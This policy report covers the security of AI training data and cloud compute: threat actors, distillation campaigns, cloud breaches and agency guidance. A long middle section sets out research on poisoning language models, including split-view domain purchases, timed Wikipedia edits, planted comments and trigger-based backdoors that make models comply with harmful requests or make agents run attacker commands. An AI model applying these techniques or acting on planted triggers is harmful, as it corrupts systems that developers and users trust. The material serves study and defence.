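# Protecting AI training data and cloud computing power as a national security problem, without stifling innovation

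## Training data, computing power and why governments want them protected

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, software code and other content after learning patterns from very large numbers of examples. Building one requires training data, the examples it learns from, and computing power, or "compute", which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Private firms hold most of both. Many AI developers rent the machines they train on from cloud providers, companies that sell the use of computers and storage over the internet.

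Protecting training data and computing power used to be left to their owners. Governments, most visibly the United States, now take a direct interest because theft or sabotage may do harm well beyond the company targeted. A foreign military could obtain a stolen model, or an intelligence agency could rely on a corrupted one.

### What goes in and what comes out

The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026), divides training into two phases. In pre-training, the model gains broad knowledge by learning to predict what comes next in enormous datasets of text, including much of the public internet. In post-training, developers refine it on smaller, more carefully chosen material. They may train it to imitate high-quality solutions to problems, or set it difficult problems and reward it when it solves them. For the second method, they often build reinforcement-learning environments,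 which are simulated workplaces or tasks with automatic grading.

These materials need different kinds of protection. Rivals can collect public web pages themselves, so keeping them secret does little good. But anyone can publish a web page, and the developer seldom knows who did, so tampering is a risk. Theft is the main worry for expert-written solutions and custom-built environments, because they are expensive to make and a competitor who obtains them avoids that expense.

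Training produces a model's weights, the billions or even trillions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a thief who copies them gets the benefit of the data and the months of computing without paying for either. Even a very large model's weights fit on a few ordinary drives.

### Where everything sits in a rented cloud

*Cloudbusting* (Brackett, 2025), an issue brief from the Atlantic Council think tank, describes cloud computing as metered, on-demand access to computing resources. The customer specifies a job and the provider finds the machines to run it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the best-known "hyperscale" providers. Newer firms such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Crusoe, sometimes called neo-clouds, specialise in AI work. The two groups are closely linked. Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in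 2024, and Google has arranged to use CoreWeave's machines to supply OpenAI. A developer's secrets may therefore pass through several companies, some too new to have much of a security record. Brackett also suggests that customers may overlook security when they are desperate for scarce chips.

In a typical training run, the developer uploads its datasets to the cloud provider's storage. Software copies them, batch by batch, into the memory of the servers that hold the chips. During the run, the servers save copies of the unfinished weights to storage so that a hardware failure does not wipe out weeks of work. When training ends, the developer loads the finished weights onto other servers, which answer users' requests. Encryption can protect the files in storage and on the network, but ordinary chips must decrypt data before they can calculate with it. At that point, the developer depends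 on the provider to keep everyone else out.

Provider and customer share the work of protecting all this. The NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency, sets out the usual split, which varies with the service:

- A customer who rents basic infrastructure (servers, storage, networks) leaves the physical equipment to the provider, along with the isolation of one customer from another. The customer looks after the operating system, the applications and the network rules.
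- On a managed platform, the provider also secures the operating system and the platform software. The customer answers for its own code, for the data it uses and for the settings.
- With finished software, such as email or a ready-made data-modelling service, the customer mostly has settings and access permissions to manage.

In every version, customers remain responsible for their data, their accounts and deciding who has access. According to the NSA, customers often assume that the provider's duty to protect their data is broader than it is. Cloud platforms carry out customers' instructions automatically, with no human at the provider checking them. If a developer accidentally makes a storage folder full of training data public, the provider has no duty to detect intruders who exploit the mistake. In a companion list of ten protective measures, the NSA attributes many cloud breaches to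 customers' misconfigurations. Customers usually cannot test the provider's underlying infrastructure and have to rely on outside assessors.

### Three properties to protect

Security specialists sort harms by which of three properties an attacker destroys. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read something, integrity means nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means it works when its users need it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive of 5 June on AI in national security, defines "AI security" as protecting these properties from design through deployment, across everything from chips and cloud services to data pipelines and models.

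| Property | Harm to training data | Harm to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | A rival copies a licensed or expert-written dataset | An intruder on the server reads data or weights during processing |
| Integrity | An attacker plants examples that teach the model something false (data poisoning) | An attacker alters the training software or the chips' built-in code, and the run yields a corrupted model |
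| Availability | An attacker deletes a dataset or locks it for ransom | An outage, a hijacked account or a bomb stops the run |

Some of what worries governments fits none of these categories. Suppose a laboratory with military ties in a country of concern (a state that US rules name as a security risk) pays for time on advanced chips and trains a model. It has not read anyone's secrets, altered any data or interrupted any service. *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith's 2026 testimony to the House intelligence committee, calls this the remote-access loophole, in which a Chinese company that cannot legally import a chip may still be able to rent thousands of identical ones in an overseas data centre. Closing the loophole requires rules about who may rent the chips, because better security does not keep out a paying customer.

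### Who attacks

Criminals want money and tend to take whatever they can easily reach. Brackett cites a study by the firm Orca Security in which attackers used keys to Amazon's cloud within two minutes of the keys appearing publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Careful configuration stops many of these attackers, who scan the whole internet for mistakes.

Insiders already have access that outsiders would have to steal. In January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. According to Feith, Ding stole over 2,000 pages of material on Google's AI work while quietly setting up a company in China. A cloud provider's staff are insiders too. Brackett recounts a ProPublica investigation of Microsoft's "digital escorts", people with security clearances but little technical expertise. They supervised engineers, some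 of them in China, who worked on cloud systems that the US Defense Department used. Microsoft has reportedly ended the practice for the department.

Commercial rivals can buy access to a competitor's model and train their own on its answers, a technique known as distillation, so they may not need to break in. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, describes campaigns that the developer Anthropic traced to three Chinese labs. Proxy services ran networks of fraudulent accounts, one with more than 20,000 at a time, and mixed the copying with unrelated requests to hide it. When Anthropic banned accounts, replacements appeared within hours. The largest campaign, by the company MiniMax, involved over 13 million exchanges.

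State intelligence services are the hardest to keep out. Feith told the committee that no private company can match their capabilities. They also have ways to get data besides hacking. Lohn (2026) testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China buys compiled data from vendors, gathers more through its position in markets such as commercial drones, and intercepts data in transit around the world. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that US firms sell some training data to Chinese labs, so China need not take it covertly.

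Real cases fall into more than one of these classes. Ding was an insider with a competing business, and economic espionage is by definition meant to benefit a foreign state. Feith noted that in April 2026 the White House described the distillation campaigns as deliberate, industrial in scale and based mainly in China. A firm that blocks a suspicious account often does not know whether it has stopped a fraudster, a competitor or a spy.

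### How this became a national security matter

During the Cold War, much of the most sensitive US technology sat in government laboratories, military facilities and a fairly limited set of defence contractors. Feith mainly argued that an extraordinary share of it now sits in commercial labs, cloud platforms and data centres, whose employees travel, publish and change jobs. Compute matters especially because China is short of it. Feith said the leading American AI chips were roughly five times as powerful as China's best, and cited an estimate that Huawei may produce one to two percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. These are an advocate's figures, since Feith was arguing for tighter controls. The security agencies are also customers, and NSPM-11 directs them to adopt the most advanced commercial models without delay, so weaknesses in a private company's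 data or servers can become weaknesses in military and intelligence work.

Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Marine Corps University, had made an early version of the case on 19 September 2023 at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's open hearing, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In *Addressing the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jensen, 2023), he asked the senators to imagine a hunt for mobile missile launchers in a future crisis. An adversary who knew it was under observation could poison the data behind the analysis, so that every model misidentified a school bus as a launcher. Jensen worried less about the single error than about its effect on commanders, who might lose confidence in otherwise accurate models.

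Jensen also warned that data centres would become "prime targets for cyber operations and even kinetic strikes in future wars". He expected the side that updated its models faster as the enemy changed its methods to have the advantage, and those constant updates would require data centres. Data centres have since come under attack. His testimony also mentioned the trade-off between closed systems, which are more secure, and open ones, which learn faster.

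These scenarios were hypothetical, and Jensen offered no case of a poisoned intelligence model. The school-bus example also blurs two techniques that call for different defences, corrupting the examples a model learns from and showing a finished model something deceptive. Still, the testimony listed both data and data centres as things to defend, and official documents soon did the same. In May 2025 the NSA, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and foreign partners issued joint advice on securing AI data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the alert announcing the advice, was addressed to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

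The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which AGORA reproduces in full in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), followed two months later. The line "High-quality data has become a national strategic asset" introduces a section on building scientific datasets, which says that other countries have amassed more of them. Most of the section's recommendations would make data easier to use. One would have federally funded researchers disclose the non-sensitive datasets that their AI models use. The section also recommends secure computing environments for restricted federal data, but it is mainly about having more data.

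Elsewhere, the plan has a short section on protecting AI innovations. Its single recommendation is that several departments work with leading developers to guard against hackers, insiders and other threats. The plan describes data poisoning as a danger to critical infrastructure and to the government's own systems. It is more specific about computing power. It calls for military and intelligence data centres that can withstand the most capable state attackers, priority access to commercial computing for the Defense Department in an emergency, and location checks on advanced chips to help keep them out of countries of concern.

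### What to protect, and at whose expense

The first of two recurring policy questions is what must be protected against whom. It is reasonable to expect a startup to keep its passwords off public websites, but less reasonable to expect it to hold off a foreign intelligence service. The Action Plan calls for that level of protection only in data centres that serve the military and the intelligence agencies. Deciding which companies need stronger protection is difficult because a company's importance can change within months. Feith proposed that the government watch for firms crossing a "counterintelligence threshold" and offer them threat intelligence and voluntary security assessments, without turning every promising startup into a classified contractor.

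A company deciding how much to spend on security has less reason to weigh the harm a breach would do to everyone else than to weigh its own losses, so it will tend to spend too little. US policy has so far relied mostly on cooperation. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), makes it policy to work with the private sector to protect American intellectual property from adversaries. Its section on frontier models rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. NSPM-11 directs agencies to help "willing" companies with staff vetting, joint exercises and data centre security.

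Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that securing the leading labs is a national security responsibility and should not be left to private business decisions. Lohn told the commission, according to Georgetown University's CSET, that taxpayers should demand assurances that developers can protect the technology before supporting them with finance, infrastructure or regulatory relief. Either approach could raise the cost of building AI, which large firms can absorb more easily than small ones. According to the Action Plan, the long-term contracts needed for large-scale compute are already far beyond the budgets of most academics and many startups.

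## Tampering with training data

An attacker who poisons training data, by planting or altering examples, may only want to make the model worse or bias its answers. An attacker can also create a backdoor by pairing a trigger, which can be an odd string of characters or an ordinary phrase, with some behaviour. The finished model acts normally until the trigger appears in its input, so an analyst could rely on it for months before the attacker used the trigger.

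To affect the finished model, hostile material has to reach a web page or dataset that the developer collects. It then has to get past the developer's filtering and change the model during pre-training, and that change has to last through post-training. Researchers have mostly studied these steps one at a time.

### Getting into the corpus

In most early work on poisoning, researchers assumed that an attacker could alter the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) and found two cheap ways to do it.

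Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions. Users download the pictures themselves, often years after the curators compiled the list. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying for them, and whoever buys a lapsed domain can choose which pictures later users receive. Researchers call this split-view poisoning because the curator and the later user see different things at the same address.

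Researchers looked up the domains in ten datasets and priced the expired ones. For about $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists of several hundred million captioned images. To check whether people still downloaded such lists, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To test the effect, they swapped 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy mislabelled the targeted picture 60 percent of the time.

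The other method, frontrunning, relies on making a malicious edit to a Wikipedia article just before it is copied for training. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but AI developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which keep the edit even after the live page is corrected. An attacker could time the edit because the snapshot software visited articles in a predictable order. Without making any edits, Carlini and colleagues used past snapshots and 18 months of edit records to estimate that an attacker could have altered 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles. The median across the languages they compared was 8.2 percent. They acknowledged that account bans and limits on rapid editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

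The prices and percentages are from 2022 and 2023, and several curators have since changed their practices. Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used lapsed domains in this way, and found none. But TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who now openly hope to make commercial chatbots useless by corrupting their training data.

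### Getting past the filters

Wikipedia and a few image lists make up a small part of the data used to train language models. Most of the data comes from general web crawls, which developers strip of menus and advertising, sort by language and score for quality. An attacker who plants text on a random page does not know whether it will survive this processing.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put numbers on the problem for one obvious route, the public comment section. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. On stored copies of those pages they replaced real comments with planted ones. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of the resulting documents passed the filters of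 a well-known open dataset. Multiplying the three gives the chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about one page in 750.

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final corpus would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could reach that many. They also tested programmatic advertisements and found that these would fail, because the training pipeline does not extract their text.

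The estimate is based on one public set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. Websites may also block automated commenters in ways that a stored page does not show. Still, the public filters judge the general quality of whole documents, so one hostile comment under a sensible article makes little difference to how they rate it.

### How many documents it takes

Until 2025, researchers usually described the amount of poisoned text as a percentage of the training data. This implied that larger models were safer, because an attacker would have to write more text as the datasets grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for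 data science and AI.

The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Larger models got proportionally more text, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. An attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger phrase but otherwise wrote normally. The researchers also varied the amount of clean text and ran each set-up three times, training 72 models in all.

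Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents worked at every model size, while one hundred did not work reliably at any. The measure of success was the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded writing, and the rise in the poisoned models exceeded 200.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The share of the corpus follows by division:

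| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

About one token in 620,000 was poisoned in the largest corpus. The poisoned share fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack worked about as well. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a form of post-training. The researchers trained a model to comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained a trigger, and the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

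Souly and colleagues used a backdoor that triggers gibberish because it can be measured in a freshly pre-trained model, whereas many harmful behaviours only become measurable after more training. But a model that produces gibberish on command is of limited use to a spy, and this behaviour may be easier to learn than inserting a subtle flaw into software. The researchers did not test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. They also did not pre-train any model larger than 13 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

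Anthropic, in its own account of the work, argued that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first and the defender can inspect both the data and the model afterwards. It added that the attacker's main difficulty was getting text into the corpus at all, rather than the number of documents, since someone who could guarantee that a single page entered could simply make that page longer. The measurements by Graf and colleagues suggest that a persistent attacker using a program to post comments could overcome much of that difficulty.

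### Replications and limits in 2026

Some later experiments have also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, though the number needed is not always 250. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, which the researchers trained to make hidden calls to outside software. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 percent of the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000 examples. Extra clean data did not protect the model and instead helped hide the backdoor, because without enough normal examples the model misbehaved all the time, which made the tampering obvious.

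A tentative mathematical explanation is that diluting poisoned data hinders an attacker much less when a system learns its own features. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses how strong a trigger, α, an attacker needs to backdoor a single artificial neuron when poison makes up a share π of the data. As π shrinks, α grows as π^(−1/2) if the neuron cannot learn new features of its input, but only as π^(−1/4) if it can. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 10,000 therefore forces the attacker to make the trigger 100 times as strong in the first case, but only 10 times as strong in the second. Because a single neuron is far simpler than a language model, this is only a plausible mechanism.

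*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that breaks the rule. One model wrote short answers to everyday questions while secretly favouring a target such as the United Kingdom, and every answer in which the preference showed was then deleted. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. The percentage of poisoned examples mattered rather than the number, since 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Most of the tests used datasets that were poisoned throughout, which a dishonest data vendor could arrange but a stranger leaving comments on websites could not.

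Whether the effect of poisoned data survives post-training seems to depend on the behaviour the data trains. Graf and colleagues trained models on text in which 0.1 percent was comments favouring one company over a rival. Their largest poisoned model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred that company in 71.5 percent of comparisons, against 52.5 percent for a clean model. After ordinary instruction training, the rates were 54.0 and 51.3 percent, and the larger models had lost more of the effect than the smaller ones.

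Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, got a more worrying result with agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pre-training text and kept all later training clean. When the trigger was present, their largest agent (4 billion parameters) issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on about 92 percent of test requests. Larger models were more vulnerable. A backdoor may last longer than a general preference because clean examples seldom contain the trigger, so the model has little chance to unlearn the response.

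That experiment poisoned a tenth of a percent of the corpus, or about 100 million tokens, some 240 times what Souly and colleagues used. With a different kind of trigger, the same dose succeeded only around 10 percent of the time. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison for that weaker trigger to 2,500 documents, still ten times the 250 that Souly and colleagues used, the agent obeyed on 1.4 percent of requests in a single run. An agent in wide use would meet the trigger many times, though, and at that rate would still sometimes obey.

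An attacker needs much less poisoned data to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), 19 poisoned examples in a set of roughly 550 gave the attacker about even odds of success, and a few more made the backdoor close to certain. The model's accuracy on clean test questions hardly changed. Hu and colleagues likewise found that their poisoned models matched clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a developer who checks only whether a model still performs well will probably miss a backdoor. Datasets and saved models that developers download ready-made can also be poisoned. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how these could lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

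### What the security agencies advise

NSA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025), joint guidance whose foreign partners were agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, divides the risks into three areas. The data supply chain covers data that others collected or curated, and data that an organisation fails to protect after receiving it. Maliciously modified data covers poisoning and related tampering. Data drift happens naturally as the world comes to differ from the examples a model learned from.

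The agencies then recommend ten steps:

1. Use reliable sources and keep records of where data came from.
2. Verify that data has not changed in storage or transit.
3. Use digital signatures to authenticate each revision.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and control access to it.
6. Encrypt it.
7. Store it on certified devices.
8. Use privacy-preserving techniques, such as masking personal details.
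9. Erase drives properly before reusing or discarding them.
10. Reassess the risks continually.

The first three steps deal most directly with poisoning. Much of the rest is general security, which helps at least as much against theft. The agencies call filtering out hostile material at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and say that prescribing precise methods is impractical for now.

Later research casts doubt on one of their suggestions, which is to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples when these are few. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred poisoned samples could be enough to poison a model, however much clean text surrounded them. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) even reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect, at least in small models and mostly for harmless traits such as a fondness for owls. Dilution did weaken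 the attack that Draganov and colleagues devised, but a developer who does not know which attack to expect cannot rely on it.

The agencies' guidance on telling drift from attack has a similar weakness. They say slow changes in a model's performance suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest tampering, but a backdoor can leave performance unchanged until somebody uses the trigger.

### How hashes, signatures and records work

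A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one pixel of a picture produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. A curator can publish the hash of every item alongside its web address. The downloader's software then recalculates each hash and discards any file that does not match. This stops split-view poisoning, because the buyer of a lapsed domain cannot serve a new picture that matches the old hash.

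Carlini and colleagues recommended that the curators they had studied publish hashes, and six datasets did so. They also added a hash check to the most popular downloading tool. Hashes help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets already published hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

Harmless changes cause more trouble for hash checks, because websites resize and recompress their pictures all the time. When Carlini and colleagues went back to a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018, they found 2.9 million still online, of which only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring an exact match would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Looser "perceptual" hashes tolerate small alterations, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that still matches.

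Hashes also don't show who published them. If an intruder can replace both the data and its hashes, the altered data will pass every check. A digital signature guards against this. The curator signs the list of hashes with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The agencies want the original data signed, and every later revision signed by the person who made it. This protection depends on the key staying secret and its holder being honest.

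Provenance records show where an item came from, when it arrived and who has altered it since. The agencies recommend a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not quietly remove them. If the ledger fails its check at the start of a training run, they advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database. The records are especially useful after an attack is discovered, because a developer can use them to find everything else that came from the same source.

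None of these tools can show whether data was clean to begin with. A hash shows only that a file has not changed since the hash was calculated. If a hostile comment was already on a page when the crawler copied it, the hash will still match, the signature will be valid and the ledger will record the correct website. A curator who waits until publication to calculate hashes may also include images that an attacker has substituted since collection began. COYO-700M took almost a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1 percent of its images were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000 in total.

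Inspecting the data before hashing it catches the cruder attacks, but the attack by Draganov and colleagues survived all 11 defences they tried on the data itself, including one in which another model paraphrased every answer. Auditing the finished model by questioning it sometimes exposed the planted preference, though less often when the preference was hidden behind a trigger.

### What a small team can do for itself

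Where the curator supplies hashes, a team of three can check them with free software and little effort. The same team can hash and sign its own fine-tuning data, restrict who may edit it and log changes. This is worth doing because a few dozen bad examples in a fine-tuning set can be enough to corrupt a model. If the product is an agent, Hu and colleagues recommend running it in an isolated environment, giving it few permissions and asking a human to confirm risky commands. These controls work even when the team doesn't know that its model contains a backdoor.

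The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to vet a web crawl to avoid web-crawled datasets until some "trust infrastructure" exists. Taken literally, that would bar most startups and university groups from pre-training a language model on the open web. A team that builds on somebody else's model still inherits the effects of any tampering that developer failed to catch. The agencies suggest asking for a formal certificate, but a supplier can only certify that it knows of no compromised data.

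It makes more sense for one organisation to do this work once for everybody. Wikipedia could hold back each snapshot while trusted editors apply late corrections. Carlini and colleagues estimated that lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50 to 90 percent. The operator of a public crawl could remove comments, or flag text added to an old page since the last visit, as Graf and colleagues propose. They also found WordPress, a publishing system, on 85 percent of the pages with comments, so safer default settings there would protect many sites at once.

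A verified copy of the original files would solve the problem of pictures that no longer match their hashes. Curators publish lists of web addresses instead because of copyright, privacy and storage costs, which would also hinder a public archive. A store of trusted hashes is easier to provide, and Carlini and colleagues set one up for some of the datasets they studied. A shared copy also concentrates the risk, since one corrupted snapshot would reach every team that relied on it. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest public logs of what each curator has released, so that outsiders could notice if a curator gave different users different data or altered an entry later.

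## Leaks and theft of training data in the cloud

A thief needs to reach only one copy of the training data. The owner may have left the storage open or lost control of its passwords and digital keys. The barrier between two customers on a shared server may fail, or attackers may break into a supplier that holds a copy. Companies seldom announce that somebody has copied a dataset. Most of what the public knows comes from security researchers who report openings they find, and from the notices US states require when a breach exposes personal information. Neither source is meant to count lost training data, so the public record probably understates the problem.

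### Storage left open by mistake

In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published image-recognition models on GitHub, with a link for downloading the files from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Whoever creates such a link chooses which files it opens, whether visitors can change them and when it expires. This link opened the entire storage account, let visitors delete or overwrite anything and, after a renewal in 2021, would have worked until 2051. It exposed 38 terabytes of private files, according to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* by Wiz, the cloud-security firm that discovered the mistake. The files included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Wiz told Microsoft on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled the link two days later. Microsoft said the leak had exposed no customer data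 (Fortune, 2023).

The storage account looked private the whole time. The user's browser creates links of this type and Azure keeps no record of them, so an administrator cannot list the ones in circulation. Logs would show whether anyone had used a link, but customers had to switch them on for each storage account and pay extra. Without logs, an owner cannot tell whether strangers used a link before the researchers found it. Wiz recommends keeping public files in a separate storage account, where a faulty link can do little harm.

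In January 2025, when the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek was attracting worldwide attention for its R1 model, the security firm Wiz found that one of the company's databases was open to the internet without a password. Wiz found it within minutes of checking DeepSeek's public web addresses. The database held over a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of internal systems. Visitors could run any command on the database. They might also have been able to read other files on the server, though Wiz did not try to. DeepSeek promptly secured the database after Wiz reported the problem.

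Chat logs are potential training data because developers can use real conversations to improve later models. The size of a leak is a poor guide to its importance. A set of expert-written problems with its grading code might fit on a memory stick and still be worth more to a competitor than terabytes of video.

### Stolen keys and passwords

A thief with valid credentials looks like the customer to a cloud platform. Criminals collect credentials that programmers leave exposed, sometimes within minutes, as the Orca Security experiment on GitHub showed. The best-documented case involved one of the cloud provider's own keys.

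In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, using a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. When a user logs in, the service issues a signed token, which it then accepts as proof of identity. With the key, the hackers could forge tokens for other people. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work for government and company accounts too.

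The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts that studied major incidents, counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims. The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for more detailed logs than many customers had. Microsoft could not establish how the intruders got the key, and the board concluded that the company could have prevented the intrusion.

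The hackers took email in this case, but cloud storage also relies on signed tokens. A developer that uses strong passwords and restricts its staff's access can still lose data if the provider mishandles a signing key.

### Failures of the walls between customers

Cloud providers often run several customers' jobs on one server. Virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems, separate these jobs more strongly than containers do. Containers are lighter packages of software that share the server's operating system, so a flaw in that system can let a program in one container take over the whole server.

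In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The toolkit ran part of its set-up work with full control of the server, but accepted instructions from the container it was setting up. A customer who rented GPU time and supplied a malicious container could therefore have broken out of it onto the server and reached other customers' data and models. NVIDIA released a corrected version. No known theft led researchers to the flaw, so nobody can say how much data it exposed.

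In a second brief on cloud security, the Atlantic Council (2026) used the case to point out that a flaw in a popular component affects customers whichever provider they choose. Separately built cloud services often contain the same open-source software or follow the same design. Yet when a researcher finds a weakness on one platform, no organisation is responsible for checking the others for it.

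### Breaches at suppliers

Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers. In late March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that programmers use to connect their software to AI services. The code collected credentials from any system that installed it.

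The malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. But many systems fetch new versions automatically, and SecurityWeek cited an estimate that 36 percent of cloud environments contained LiteLLM. Mercor described itself as one of thousands of companies affected. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the experts whose data the intruder took, says the intruder had access from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data.

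The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a law firm's page about the case, gives the breakdown alleged in one complaint:

| Material | Alleged amount |
|---|---|
| Candidate records, including CVs and Social Security numbers | 211 gigabytes |
| Interview recordings and identity documents | about 3 terabytes |
| Source code and internal systems data | 939 gigabytes |

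If these figures are right, nearly three-quarters of the stolen data was video and identity documents. None of the three categories is clearly customers' training data, though the internal files could have included some. Nolan described online reports of compromised customer datasets as unconfirmed, and OpenAI was investigating whether the breach had exposed its proprietary data.

In June, Mercor (2026) announced the results of its investigation but did not give the total volume of leaked data. It said that sensitive information had leaked for only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It also said that the effect on customers' information was very limited, because many customers use their own platforms for the experts' work. Mercor has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the explanation is plausible and useful, since a supplier cannot lose a dataset that it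 never stores.

Mercor also said that all the frontier labs had increased their work with it. But Meta ended its work with Mercor after a security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Both statements can be true only if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

On 21 October 2026, attackers got into LiteLLM again. This time, LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged, its own release system "built, signed and published" a version containing malware that stole credentials. The security improvements it had made after March did not prevent this. Checking for a genuine signature would not have protected customers either, because that system had signed the malware. LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored key to sign its releases.

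Sharing platforms are targets as well. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers exchange models and datasets.

### Flaws that providers need not disclose

When a company finds a flaw in software that runs on its customers' machines, it normally publishes the flaw with an identification number in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), because customers need to know that they must install the fix. A cloud provider can fix a flaw on its own servers without customers doing anything, and no rule then requires it to disclose the flaw.

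After the Exchange Online intrusion, the review board recommended that cloud providers disclose all security flaws in their services, including those that need no action from customers. The Atlantic Council found in March 2026 that providers still did not do so comprehensively. Microsoft and Google had promised in 2024 to publish critical flaws, but each company decides what counts as critical. A short list may therefore mean that a provider has few flaws or that it defines "critical" narrowly.

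Customers therefore cannot compare providers' security records as easily as their prices and waiting times for chips, which gives a new provider more reason to compete on price and speed than on security. The government also loses information. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited, which held 1,551 entries in March 2026, but it can list only flaws that have a CVE number. If spies use a flaw in a cloud service and the provider fixes it without getting a CVE number, the flaw will not appear in the catalogue.

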